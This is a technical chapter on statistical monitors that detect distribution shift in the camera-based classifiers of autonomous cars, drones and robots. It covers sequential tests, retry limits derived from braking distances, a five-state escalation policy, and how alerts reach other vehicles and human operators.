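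### Error rates after three tests

Suppose that each test fails by chance 5% of the time, has 90% power against the smallest harmful shift, and uses its own independent window. After three tests, the policy could raise an alarm only if all three fail:

$$0.05^3 = 0.0125\%\ \text{false alarms}, \qquad 0.9^3 = 72.9\%\ \text{detection}$$

or it could raise one if any of them fails:

$$1 - 0.95^3 = 14.3\%\ \text{false alarms}, \qquad 1 - 0.1^3 = 99.9\%\ \text{detection}$$

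A majority vote lies in between.

| Alarm rule | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| One test only | 5% | 90% |
| All three tests fail | 0.0125% | 72.9% |
| At least two of three fail | 0.7% | 97.2% |
| At least one of three fails | 14.3% | 99.9% |

A system that returns to normal as soon as a retest passes is using the rule that all three tests must fail. Under this rule, requesting more data raises the share of missed shifts from 10% to 27.1%. The rule does worse in lighter fog. If each test has only 50% power, all three will fail just 12.5% of the time. The majority vote improves on the single test in both columns but takes longer.

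When the shift is steady, pooling the images into one test detects it more often than voting across separate tests with the same false-alarm rate. For example, a one-sided test for a drop in average contrast detects the shift about 92% of the time when it pools three windows of images and its threshold is set for a 0.0125% false-alarm rate. Requiring all three separate tests to fail gives the same false-alarm rate but detects the shift only 72.9% of the time, because each test reduces its window to a pass or a failure and discards how close the result was.

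These rates apply to one round of three tests, but a car on the road runs many rounds. With 4-second windows, the car runs 900 tests an hour, so raising an alarm on every chance failure would produce about 45 false alarms an hour. Requiring three failures in a row would reduce that to about one every nine hours. As Farran (2026) explains in *When Your Model Stops Working*, a fixed-sample test repeated on an endless stream will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model stays stable. Robot monitors can avoid understating this problem by counting errors per task. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), for example, defines its false-positive rate as the probability that the monitor fires at any point in a successful episode.

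A warning threshold that looks strict at each step can still interrupt nearly every task. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to recognise the steps before a failure, and set its threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from uncorrupted runs. Their least active monitor was on for only 2.63% of steps in such runs, yet it issued 3.32 separate warnings per episode. Some of these warnings may have been justified, because OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 uncorrupted episodes in the main experiment.

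### Overlapping windows and shared references

Multiplying the error rates is only valid if the tests are independent. Many monitors use a sliding window, which drops a few old images and adds a few new ones before each test. If a window of 120 images moves forward by 12 at a time, neighbouring windows share 90% of their images. An unlucky batch that fails one test will probably fail the next two as well. For the one-sided test on average contrast, three such windows all fail by chance about 2% of the time, over 150 times the 0.0125% in the table. If the window doesn't move at all, the three tests are equivalent to one, with a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power.

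Separate windows can be dependent too. A tunnel that takes 12 seconds to drive through will affect three consecutive 4-second windows, even if the classifier reads signs well in tunnels. Waiting until the car has passed several new signs gives a more independent retest than starting again with the next frame.

The tests are also dependent because they all use the same reference set. If it happens to contain slightly too many sharp photographs, every later window will look slightly too pale. With 100 images in the reference set and 100 in each window, half of the random variation in the difference between their averages comes from the reference set, so two tests have a correlation of 0.5. The chance of three false failures then rises to about 0.5%. With 10,000 reference images and windows of 120, the correlation is about 0.01.

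### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that has the same three outcomes as SafeML's rule: accept, reject, or continue sampling. Instead of a distance, it uses the accumulated evidence for one of two hypotheses. For the sign reader, these could be ordinary conditions, with a distribution p₀, and the lightest harmful fog, with a distribution p₁. After n independent images, the likelihood ratio is

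$$\Lambda_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_1(x_i)}{p_0(x_i)}$$

The test continues while the ratio Λₙ lies between a lower boundary B and an upper boundary A. It accepts ordinary conditions when the ratio falls to B and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches A.

The boundaries follow from the error rates. Let α be the false-alarm rate and β the miss rate. Every sequence of images that ends in an alarm is at least A times as probable in fog as in ordinary conditions. Adding up all such sequences gives

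$$1-\beta \ge A\,\alpha, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A \le \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$$

Every sequence that ends in acceptance is at most B times as probable in fog as in ordinary conditions, which gives

$$\beta \le B\,(1-\alpha), \qquad \text{so} \qquad B \ge \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

Wald used the two limits as the boundaries. For 1% false alarms and 10% misses, A is 0.90/0.01 = 90 and B is 0.10/0.99, or about 0.101. The ratio usually jumps slightly past a boundary, so the test meets these error rates only approximately. With these boundaries, the false-alarm rate is at most 1/90, or about 1.1%.

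Suppose, for example, that 10% of images are pale in ordinary conditions and 40% are pale in harmful fog. Each pale image multiplies the ratio by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each normal one multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. Starting from 1, the images pale, pale, normal, pale, pale give ratios of 4, 16, 10.7, 42.7 and 171, and the test raises the alarm at the fifth image. Six normal images in a row, also starting from 1, reduce the ratio to 0.088, and the system accepts the classifier's output. By Wald's approximation, the test needs about 10 images on average in ordinary conditions and 12 in fog. A test with a fixed sample size needs 24 for the same error rates.

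The ratio in Wald's test eventually leaves the middle region even under a moderate shift, because each new image multiplies it by another factor. In SafeML, by contrast, thin fog could keep the distance in the middle band all afternoon. Wald's test takes longest here in fog where about 23% of images are pale, roughly halfway between the two hypotheses. Even then, it ends after about 18 images on average and raises an alarm about a third of the time.

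The test makes two assumptions that are hard to meet on a robot. It assumes that the designer knows p₁, which is possible for simulated fog but not for an unforeseen fault. It also assumes that all the images come from the same distribution, so it isn't built for fog that arrives partway through. The car could restart the test after each acceptance, but every restart adds another 1% chance of a false alarm. If each run uses about 10 signs, that is roughly one false alarm per thousand signs.

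### Test martingales and Ville's inequality

A test martingale removes the need for restarts. It can be described as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and, before each new image, bets that a shift has occurred. The bets must be fair when there is no shift, so that the expected wealth after the next image equals the wealth now. If Mₜ is the wealth after t images, Ville's inequality states that

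$$P\left(M_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } t\right) \le \alpha$$

when no shift has occurred. The reason is short. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100 units. A fair game can't raise the expected wealth above the initial 1 unit, so the probability of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. The monitor can therefore check after every image, for as long as it runs, and the total probability of a false alarm stays at or below 1%.

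Wald's ratio is itself a test martingale. In ordinary conditions the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the bet is fair. Used this way, the test has an alarm boundary at 100 and no lower boundary, so it keeps running rather than ending with a finding that the road is clear.

If the distributions are unknown, the monitor can bet on ranks. For each new image, it calculates a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of comparison images that look at least as unusual. If the images are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, these p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a simple algorithm that multiplies the wealth by a decreasing function of each p-value. The function must average at most 1 between 0 and 1. For example, 2 − 2p multiplies the wealth by 1.8 for a p-value of 0.1 and by 0.2 for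 a p-value of 0.9.

A robot's consecutive video frames are too closely correlated to be exchangeable, so the guarantee doesn't hold for a monitor that bets on every frame.

### Recency prediction on a taxiing aircraft

Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, built a test martingale for robots that repeat a task. They avoid most of the correlation by using one image per episode, for instance one from each time an aircraft taxis along the runway. The monitor pairs each new image with an old one that it has held back, and a small neural network guesses which is more recent. If nothing has changed, the network can do no better than a coin toss, however well its designers trained it. After n guesses, of which S were correct, the wealth is

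$$M_n = \frac{e^{S}}{\left(\frac{1+e}{2}\right)^{n}}$$

so a correct guess multiplies it by about 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. The monitor raises an alert at 100, which limits false alarms to 1%. It then adds the new image to its recent examples and updates the network, a step that took under two seconds on a laptop.

The main experiment used the X-Plane 11 flight simulator. Luo and colleagues recorded 1,000 taxi runs between 8 am and 10 pm, trained the monitor on the 639 from before 5 pm, and gave it the evening runs in order. A controller with access to the aircraft's true position steered during these recordings, so the monitors couldn't detect the shift simply because the aircraft left the runway. The two baselines were a conformal martingale from earlier work and a version using features from a pretrained network.

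| Over 100 trials | Recency prediction | Conformal martingale | Conformal with learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average runs until alert | 14.45 | 161.18 | 37.44 |
| Missed shifts | 0 | 34 | 1 |
| Average time of alert | 5:12 pm | 7:25 pm | 5:30 pm |

In a separate simulation, an aircraft steered by a camera-based network consistently failed to taxi after about 6:20 pm. Recency prediction raised an alarm 68 minutes before these consistent failures began, while the plain conformal martingale raised one 65 minutes after.

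In a test with a camera knocked askew, the recency monitor detected the change in all 100 trials, after 21.8 runs on average. It raised no false alerts in 100 trials with a straight camera. In 300 further trials without a shift, it raised two false alerts, a rate of 0.67%. This is consistent with the 1% limit, though 300 trials of 200 runs each can't confirm it precisely. The proof works best with a fresh held-back image for each guess. The day-to-night experiment had 213 held-back images for 361 evening runs, so a long trial would have had to reuse some images, which makes the guesses dependent.

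The team then tried the method on a real robot that floats on a granite table and docks with a visual target. After each episode, they added a white strip to the target to imitate paint chipping off. The monitor raised an alert at episode 21, and the robot first failed at episode 30. Neither baseline raised an alert before the failure. The test was a single sequence of episodes, so it shows that the method can work on hardware but not how often it does.

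The formula partly explains the speed of the aircraft result. Even a perfect run of guesses needs 13 episodes to reach a wealth of 100, so an average of 14.45 is close to the fastest possible. The network must also guess correctly more than 62% of the time for the wealth to grow steadily, which makes the method weaker against subtle changes. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, the method needed 312.6 images to detect JPEG compression, while the baseline with learned features needed 117.1. It needed 24.5 to detect fog, only slightly fewer than the plain conformal martingale's 27.8.

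The main limitation for the sign reader is time, because each step is an episode and 14 steps could mean 14 journeys. Luo and colleagues state that they didn't design the method to trigger an intervention within an episode. It could still warn a fleet operator when many cars each contribute an image from the same foggy morning, or help an engineer notice that a camera is ageing.

### Sequential monitors since 2025

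Conformal martingales traditionally rank each new image among all the earlier ones, so after a shift to fog, foggy images join the comparison set and make later foggy images look less unusual. Shaer and colleagues addressed this in 2026 by using a fixed reference set and penalizing every bet to compensate for errors in the reference sample.

The penalty keeps false alarms under control but wastes evidence, especially when the reference set is small. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, replace it with an exact calculation of the dependence that a shared reference set creates. With n reference images there are n + 1 possible ranks for a new image. If there is no shift, the probability that image t takes rank j is

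$$\frac{1 + N_j}{n + t}$$

where Nⱼ is the number of earlier images that took that rank. With four reference images, the first new image has a 1/5 chance of being the palest of all. If it is, the next has a 2/6 chance of also being paler than all four reference images, because the reference set may simply contain no very pale ones. By betting against these corrected probabilities, the monitor keeps its false-alarm guarantee.

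On corrupted images from CIFAR-10, another standard dataset, Kuang and Xia's method reached 80% detection after 28 images when given 20 clean reference images, while the penalised method still hadn't reached it after 5,000. With 50 reference images, Kuang and Xia's method needed 20 images and the penalised method needed 94. They also found that monitors that test only for higher or lower scores almost never detected a change that spread the scores out in both directions. A version that bets on the spread detected nearly all such changes.

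Their most important result for retesting is that, without assumptions about the distributions, a small reference set limits the test's power no matter how much operational data the car collects. For a bell-shaped score that shifts by half a standard deviation, with 20 reference images and a 5% false-alarm rate, the formula gives a maximum power of about 72%. With 100 reference images, the maximum is above 99.9%. A designer with only 20 should collect more training-condition images before deployment, since data collected on the road can't make up for them.

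A long period without a shift can also delay a later alarm, because a fixed bet loses money while conditions are normal and the monitor has to win it back first. In recency prediction, the wealth typically shrinks by about 11% per normal episode. After 100 normal episodes, the monitor would need about 44 correct guesses in a row to bring its wealth to 100, compared with 13 at the start. The aircraft experiment avoided this delay because the evening runs began as soon as monitoring did.

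Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, measured how much longer the method of Shaer and colleagues takes to detect a shift that comes late. With a shift of one standard deviation, the median delay grew from 24 observations when the shift came at the start to 216 when it came after 4,000 normal ones. Their solution divides the initial 1 unit among many gamblers who start betting at different times, so that one of them starts just after the shift with its stake intact. Because the stakes add up to 1, Ville's inequality still applies to the total. On corrupted photographs that followed 8,000 clean ones, the median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier method. However, the computation grows faster than the square of the number of images, which could be a problem for a robot that runs all day.

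Liu and colleagues also prove that some delay is unavoidable. If the probability of ever raising a false alarm must stay below a fixed limit, the monitor must become more conservative over time, and its delay must grow at least logarithmically with the time before the shift. Older methods, beginning with Page's CUSUM procedure of 1954, instead control the average time until a false alarm. Their worst-case delay doesn't grow with time, but they will eventually raise a false alarm. For a car that drives for years and has someone to reset it, a target such as one false alarm per thousand hours may be more useful than a limit on the probability of any false alarm in its lifetime.

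Even a more powerful sequential test checks only whether the distribution has changed. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) found that conformal martingales don't generally distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. In its label-shift simulations, only a small fraction of the martingales detected a shift that cut accuracy by more than 10%, even when the shift came after a period of normal data. *WATCH* (2025) adapts the approach with weighted conformal martingales, which, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), handle distribution shift explicitly.

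Other recent monitors track the model's expected error, or risk, directly. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses a martingale to detect when risk passes an agreed limit. It controls false alarms with finite samples, but offers limited assurance about the future because the next shift is unpredictable. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) raises an alarm when the average risk since monitoring began rises too far above its normal level. An average over the whole history can hide a recent change. If a classifier has a 5% error rate over 10,000 images and fog raises the rate to 40%, the running average takes another 1,667 images to reach 10%.

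## Limiting the retries and the time they take

Every retest takes time, and the robot usually keeps moving while its monitor collects the data. A car at 50 km/h travels about 56 metres during a 4-second window, so a first test and two retests take about 167 metres before any alarm. Farhad and colleagues, whose simulator batches last 4 seconds, set no limit on how often the system may ask for more data. A designer has to add a limit and should base it on the distance the car has left before a misread sign could hurt someone.

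### Working back from the hazard

In ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, the fault tolerant time interval is the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. A vehicle must detect the fault and react to it within this interval, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024). Texas Instruments applies the same limit to one of its microcontrollers, which must check itself often enough to reach a safe state before the interval ends. The standard also requires designers to divide the interval among the steps, but it gives very little guidance on how, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019).

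Fog is not an electronic fault, so the designer of a shift monitor can borrow the standard's idea of a fault tolerant time interval but cannot apply the standard directly. The start of the interval is uncertain because fog thickens gradually. The end is uncertain because, according to the 2024 paper, engineers rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins, even for ordinary faults. The designer can remove some of the guesswork by working from speeds and distances, as *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2021) does for commercial trucks.

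Suppose harmful fog begins 250 metres before a junction with a stop sign. If the classifier misreads the sign, the car may drive into crossing traffic. Each test is allotted 4.5 seconds, with 4 for sampling and up to 0.5 for computation. Another 5 seconds are allotted for the alarm to reach the driver and the driver to respond, but this figure is only a placeholder because human response times vary widely. The car then brakes gently, at 2 m/s².

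| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Window already under way when the fog begins | up to 4.5 s | 62.5 m |
| First full window in fog, with computation | 4.5 s | 62.5 m |
| Alarm delivery and driver's response | 5 s | 69.4 m |
| Braking to a stop | 6.9 s | 48.2 m |
| **Total** | **20.9 s** | **242.6 m** |

The first row is included because fog usually arrives partway through a test window. The test under way may then still pass, which wastes up to 4.5 seconds.

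The car stops 7 metres short of the junction, so there is no room for a retest. One retest would need the junction to be at least 305 metres away, and two would need 368. In general, if the hazard lies a distance D beyond the start of the shift, the number of retests allowed at speed v is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{D - d_{\text{stop}} - v\,T_{\text{alarm}}}{v\,T_{\text{test}}} \right\rfloor - 2$$

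where the brackets mean rounding down, $d_{\text{stop}}$ is the braking distance, $T_{\text{alarm}}$ covers delivery and response, and $T_{\text{test}}$ is the time for one test. The 2 accounts for the wasted window and the first test. If r is 0, the first failure has to raise the alarm. If r is negative, even the first test may finish too late.

The times in this formula should reflect slow cases rather than averages. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) describes the delay between perception and control in a driving agent as long-tailed, with rare but significant slow cases. If computation usually takes 0.1 seconds but occasionally takes 0.5, the formula should use 0.5 seconds.

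Some hazards arise too quickly for any retry limit to help. A pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead leaves the car about 2 seconds to react, which is half of one test window. A shift test can shorten the time the car drives with a bad pedestrian detector, but something else, such as a second sensor, has to protect against an individual miss.

The case for allowing any retests depends on the assumption that one wrong prediction doesn't lead directly to a hazardous event. In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) say this is true in their industrial experience because engineers have removed the single points of failure from the system. Errors that persist are more dangerous because another fault may occur in the meantime. A designer should check that this assumption holds for the function in question before letting the monitor wait for more data.

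### What the robot does while it waits

Slowing down at the first failed test leaves enough distance for a retest. If the car starts braking to 30 km/h at that point, it travels 45 metres during the retest instead of 62.5, 42 metres during the driver's 5 seconds, and 17 metres during the final stop. With one retest, it stops after 229 metres, about 13 metres less than it would need at 50 km/h with no retest. A car already travelling at 30 km/h when the fog began would have time for three retests.

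Braking suddenly in fog can cause a rear-end collision, so the car has to slow down gently. A slower car also covers less new road in each window, so the retest provides less information than the first test did.

If the doubtful component measures the gap to the vehicle ahead, the robot can keep a greater distance. At 50 km/h, every extra 14 metres gives it about one more second.

A drone can often hold its position. *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, for the open-source autopilot PX4, describes this as the default for most failures. The drone holds for a set number of seconds before it starts the failsafe action, so the user has time to notice and override it. It can't hold indefinitely, because hovering drains the battery and a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle. PX4 therefore has a setting for how long a fixed-wing aircraft that has lost its position estimate should circle in case GPS returns.

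A robot can also suspend only the function that depends on the doubtful output. In the vehicle architecture of *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), when a monitor finds an inconsistency, it excludes the perception models involved and lets the system combine the outputs of the others. The system can also fall back on a separate path that detects objects from geometry without AI.

For the sign reader, the equivalent would be for the car to ignore the sign readings, drive at 30 km/h or less, and stop at every junction on the stored map. If the car can drive safely like this, the retests no longer have to finish before the junction. They still need a time limit, because a car that drives slowly and stops at every side road is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

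### A policy in five states

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) outlines an escalation rule for autonomous systems in general. When a signal breaches a hard threshold, the system narrows the range of actions it will take. If breaches persist, it switches to a conservative policy, and in a sustained high-risk state it needs a human's authorisation before committing to anything. The paper is conceptual and doesn't specify how many breaches or seconds count as "persistent", so a robot designer has to set these values.

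The policy below does this for the sign reader. It keeps the earlier thresholds of 0.20 and 0.40 and adds a stricter one, so a test counts as clear only if its distance is 0.15 or less. A missing result counts as a failure.

| State | Entry condition | Deadline | Default on timeout | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Three clear tests in a row | 4.5 s for each result | Collecting | A test fails |
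| Collecting | First failure | 4.5 s for each result, 30 s in all | Restricted | Three clear tests in a row, or another failure |
| Restricted | Second failure, start-up, or a driver clears an alarm | 4.5 s for each result, 60 s in all | Alarm | Three clear tests in a row, or another failure |
| Alarm | Failure while restricted, distance above 0.40, or lost camera | 5 s for delivery and response | Fallback | The driver takes over or clears the alarm |
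| Fallback | No response from the driver | 7 s to stop | Brake harder | A person resets the stationary car |

In the collecting state, the car slows to 30 km/h but still obeys the signs it reads. In the restricted state, it ignores the sign reader and stops at every mapped junction. It keeps those restrictions during an alarm. Choosing a different fallback action would change only the last row.

```
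stronger = {NORMAL: COLLECTING, COLLECTING: RESTRICTED, RESTRICTED: ALARM}
limit    = {NORMAL: none,       COLLECTING: 30 s,       RESTRICTED: 60 s}

enter(s):  state = s;  clear = 0;  restart all timers

at start-up:  enter(RESTRICTED)

every 0.1 s, on a clock outside the monitor:

  if state is ALARM:
      if the driver takes over:              hand over control
      else if the driver clears the alarm:   enter(RESTRICTED)
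      else if 5 s have passed:               enter(FALLBACK)

  else if state is FALLBACK:
      if stationary and a person resets it:  enter(RESTRICTED)
      else if still moving after 7 s:        brake harder

  else:
      d = newest unread valid distance, if there is one
      if the camera is lost, or d > 0.40:
          enter(ALARM)
      else if d > 0.20, or no valid d for 4.5 s, or limit[state] has passed:
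          enter(stronger[state])
      else if there is a d:
          if d <= 0.15:  clear = clear + 1
          else:          clear = 0
          if clear = 3 and state is not NORMAL:  enter(NORMAL)
```

In the junction example, a car in moderate fog with a distance of 0.30 fails the first test after at most 125 metres and the retest after 170. It is then in the restricted state, 80 metres from a junction on its map, and needs 17 metres to stop. If it passes the retest by chance, it stays in the collecting state at 30 km/h, and failing the next test still puts it in the restricted state 42 metres before the junction.

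The 30-second limit is for cases where haze keeps the distance between 0.15 and 0.20. Results in that range are neither failures nor clear passes, so without the limit the car could remain in the collecting state for hours.

If the hazard leaves no time for a retest, the first failure should put the robot directly into the restricted state. If the robot can't operate safely without the doubtful output, the first failure should lead directly to the alarm. When two monitors call for different responses, the robot should follow the stronger one, as PX4 does when its failsafes conflict.

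*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents a comparable supervisor for robots, with states that include running, paused, escalated and recovering. The supervisor treats timeouts and inconsistent perception as failures, and its responses include a limited number of retries, a return to an earlier safe state, and human takeover. When conditions drifted in simulation, it reduced the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. It detected 61.3% of violations, but this figure mostly reflects the simulated detectors, whose average sensitivity the team set at 60%.

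### Missing windows, lost cameras and crashed monitors

A program that runs only when data arrive can't respond when the data stop. *Maxwait* (2026) describes an automatic emergency brake that avoids this problem. It combines lidar and radar, and a local timer starts the braking routine, which uses whichever readings have arrived and can fall back on lidar alone. The routine detects missing inputs within a bounded time, even if the whole network has failed, as long as the local computer is running.

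The pseudocode has its own clock for this reason. If the monitor crashes just after a clear test, the car slows after 4.5 seconds, stops using the sign reader after 9, and raises an alarm after 13.5. The same sequence follows if the monitor keeps returning "not a number", because that isn't a valid distance. If the camera is lost, the car raises an alarm at once, because waiting longer won't produce a window.

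The clock doesn't help if the program containing it crashes too. The car's motion controller should therefore require a new permission from that program, say every half second, and start the fallback action itself when the permissions stop. One of Kaakai and Raffi's design principles is that a monitor must not share failure modes with the function it monitors, so the motion controller shouldn't share a processor or power supply with the camera software.

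The deadline should apply to a general window of camera frames, which fills whenever the camera works. It should not apply to SafeML's separate windows for each class of sign, because on a quiet road the car might wait an hour to collect fifteen 60 km/h signs. If every unfilled window raised an alarm after 4.5 seconds, the car would never leave the alarm state. Instead, the monitor can mark each unfilled class as untested, and the car can ignore readings of that class that would allow it to speed up. The monitor should also discard images that are hours old.

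The robot acts on old information until a timeout expires. According to PX4's documentation, the timeout for a lost radio link has to be short because the drone keeps following the last command it received until the timeout ends.

### Persistence, hysteresis and the return to normal

A persistence rule acts only after a condition has lasted for a set time or number of tests. Drone autopilots use short times. By default, PX4's failure detector triggers when pitch or roll has exceeded its limit for 0.3 seconds. In ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, the *EKF Failsafe* triggers when two of three uncertainty measures (compass, position and velocity) stay above a threshold for 1 second.

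A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in one second. Waiting for three failed 4-second windows instead of one delays the alarm by 9 seconds, in which the car travels 125 metres if it doesn't slow down. Overlapping windows would shorten this delay but provide less independent evidence. The five-state policy skips the wait when the distance between the distributions is above 0.40.

Hysteresis means a stricter condition for leaving a state than for entering it. Suppose haze keeps the true distance near 0.20 and successive tests give 0.21, 0.19, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.21. With a single threshold of 0.20 and no memory, the car would alternately slow down and speed up after each result. Under the five-state policy, none of these results counts as clear, so the failures accumulate and the third raises an alarm.

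The drawback is a slower return to normal driving. After the fog lifts, the car needs three clear windows, and the window already under way may not count, so the return can take 18 seconds. Driving at 30 km/h instead of 50 for that long adds about 7 seconds to the journey. Chance failures also delay the car on clear days. If 1% of acceptable windows fail and 95% are clear, the car will spend roughly two minutes of every hour in the collecting state.

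Setting the exit threshold too low causes a worse problem. If only half of acceptable windows count as clear, the car needs an average of 14 tests to get three clear ones in a row, but only six fit into the 30-second limit. About two thirds of single chance failures would then put the car in the restricted state on a clear road. The designer can avoid this by choosing the exit threshold from the same calibration windows as the lower threshold and checking how often three consecutive windows fall below it.

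NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* learns the normal brightness, contrast, sharpness, level of detail and colour of each installed camera's images, then reports whether the images are still trustworthy. It reports a change only when a condition is sustained, so a brief glitch doesn't make its verdict switch back and forth. It marks every camera as invalid at start-up and restores trust only after a sustained streak of healthy frames. SAIM also marks a camera as invalid if the video is lost or corrupted, or if SAIM's own analysis fails. NVIDIA's description includes no detection rates or delays, so it can guide a design but isn't evidence that the product makes a robot safer.

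SAIM also repeats each camera's current verdict every 30 seconds, so that the receiving software can recover the state after a restart. A car at 50 km/h travels 417 metres in that time. If the software treated every camera as healthy after a restart, it could use a fogged one for the whole distance. On a vehicle, the software should start in the restricted state and request the current verdict immediately.

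## Alerting other robots and human operators

In the five-state policy, a car stops using its sign reader after the second failed test and calls the driver after the third. Other cars may need an alert before the driver does, because some of them may be relying on the first car's readings or heading for the same fog. They can process a model version, a map position and an expiry time immediately, but they need a fixed rule for how to respond. A driver needs a few short sentences explaining the situation and can then use judgement.

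### A message to other robots

If a doubtful car asks its neighbours what they see, as Aslansefat and colleagues propose, a bare "60" is of little use when the neighbour's own shift test is failing. Every shared reading therefore needs a status, and the car has to tell the others when that status changes. Suppose the car drives into moderate fog just after 8:14 and fails two tests. It could send this:

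```
id:                 car17-0412
output:             traffic_sign_class
status:             distrusted
model:              sign_reader_4.2
camera:             front, type C3
road:               Mill Road, northbound, km 2.10 to 2.27
distrusted_since:   08:14:00.0
sent:               08:14:13.5
road_warning_ends:  08:19:13.5
evidence:           2 failed tests, distances 0.30 and 0.29
cause:              unknown
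all_receivers:      discard car17's sign readings made since 08:14:00.0,
                    until car17 sends status "trusted"
same_model:         drive km 2.10 to 2.27 in COLLECTING;
                    count only tests made inside that stretch
```

The period of distrust starts 9 seconds before the first failed result so that it also covers the previous window, when the fog may have arrived.

The road warning expires after 5 minutes because fog moves and because a car that has lost its radio link can't cancel it. The sender's camera readings stay excluded even after the warning expires, until the car reports three clear tests. This way, a camera isn't trusted again just because its monitor has crashed and stopped reporting.

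Cars with the same sign reader drive the foggy stretch at 30 km/h in the collecting state, where a single failed test makes them ignore the sign reader. They count only tests made inside the stretch. Otherwise, three clear tests on the approach, which take 13.5 seconds, would return them to normal driving just before the fog. Receivers also need to check a digital signature on each message, since a forged warning could slow the whole fleet.

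### When a warning should spread through the fleet

How widely a car should share a warning depends on why the test failed, which one car usually can't determine. Results from other cars help narrow down the cause.

| Likely cause | Evidence from other cars | Who needs the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wet or cracked lens | They pass the same stretch with clear tests | Cars that use this car's readings |
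| Fog | Cars with various models fail on the same stretch | All cars heading there |
| Update that changed the camera's colours | Updated cars fail on many roads and others don't | All updated cars, and the developers |

Cars can fail their tests at the same time by chance, which can look like a shared fault. If each test fails by chance 5% of the time, two or more cars in a fleet of ten will fail in the same 4-second window nearly 80 times an hour. A fleet warning could instead be sent only when at least two cars fail all three tests in the same round of three, which would happen by chance less than once in 4,000 hours.

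That figure assumes that the cars' results are independent. Ten cars with the same reference set share any fault in it, and cars in a convoy all drive through the same tunnel. Agreement between cars with different models is therefore better evidence of fog than agreement between cars with the same model.

A warning should make the receiving car more cautious, but only its own test failures or a person should trigger a stronger response. If each false alarm stopped all ten cars, every car would stop about once an hour, even with three failures required. A car that has slowed down because of a warning shouldn't send one itself until its own tests fail. Otherwise, two cars could keep renewing each other's warnings long after the fog had lifted.

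Disabling the sign reader in every car is a bigger step, which developers should normally take only after checking labelled images and finding that the model misreads signs. A shift test can't establish this, even if a hundred cars fail it.

### A message to the operator

*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which notifying a human operator was the most common way of handling errors in autonomous components, at 30%, compared with 20% for handing over control and 16% for autonomous action. The figures come from 34 respondents, who could choose several answers. The full set of published figures adds up to only 97%, so they are probably shares of all the answers given, and the share of developers who notify an operator may be well above 30%.

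The survey answers are also older than the publication date suggests, since the team collected them in spring 2019. The largest group of respondents, 40%, worked in the space industry, and only 12% of the autonomous components used machine learning. Developers reported moderate or major difficulty with human-computer interaction for just 9% of components, though operators might have answered differently.

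For the driver in the fog, the alarm could read:

> Take over driving within 10 seconds.
> The car can't read road signs reliably, probably because of fog.
> It is driving at 30 km/h and stopping at every junction on its map.
> Take the wheel, or press CLEAR to let the car continue slowly without reading signs.
> If you do nothing, the car will stop.

The message to the driver doesn't need to include the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. It should describe any cause it gives as "likely", because a failed shift test only shows that the images look unusual. The car might infer fog from a weather report or from other cars' warnings. If it has no such evidence, the message should give the cause as unknown, so that the driver also considers a dirty lens.

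A remote operator can't look out of the windscreen, so the alarm should open the live video, the car's position on a map and the last few images that failed the test. It should also show how old the video is, because a frozen picture of a clear road can mislead the operator, which is worse than showing no picture.

*Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) outlines a similar exchange for drones that search rivers for people. If a drone detects a person with enough confidence in familiar conditions, it starts tracking and notifies the operator. In unfamiliar conditions, such as snow that was absent from the training data, it sends a high-priority alert and asks for permission. The operator can confirm the sighting, reject it or request more images, in which case the drone moves to get a better view. If the detection is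 less confident, the drone sends a low-priority alert and carries on.

The team had not implemented the full scheme, and its rules provide for no alert when the model's confidence falls below a minimum. In snow, the model might give a real person a score below that minimum, and the operator would then not hear about the person or the model's difficulty. A failed shift test should therefore raise its own alert, whether or not the model has detected anything.

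### How many alarms one operator can handle

If every chance failure raises an alarm, one robot raises 45 false alarms an hour and ten raise 450, or one every 8 seconds. Requiring three failures in a row reduces this to about one an hour for all ten, if the tests are independent.

Under ISA-18.2, an American alarm-management standard for the process industries, an average of about 6 alarms an hour is acceptable for one operator, and about 12 is the most that is manageable. An operator with ten robots would receive alarms at a rate far above both limits under the single-failure rule and well below them under the three-failure rule.

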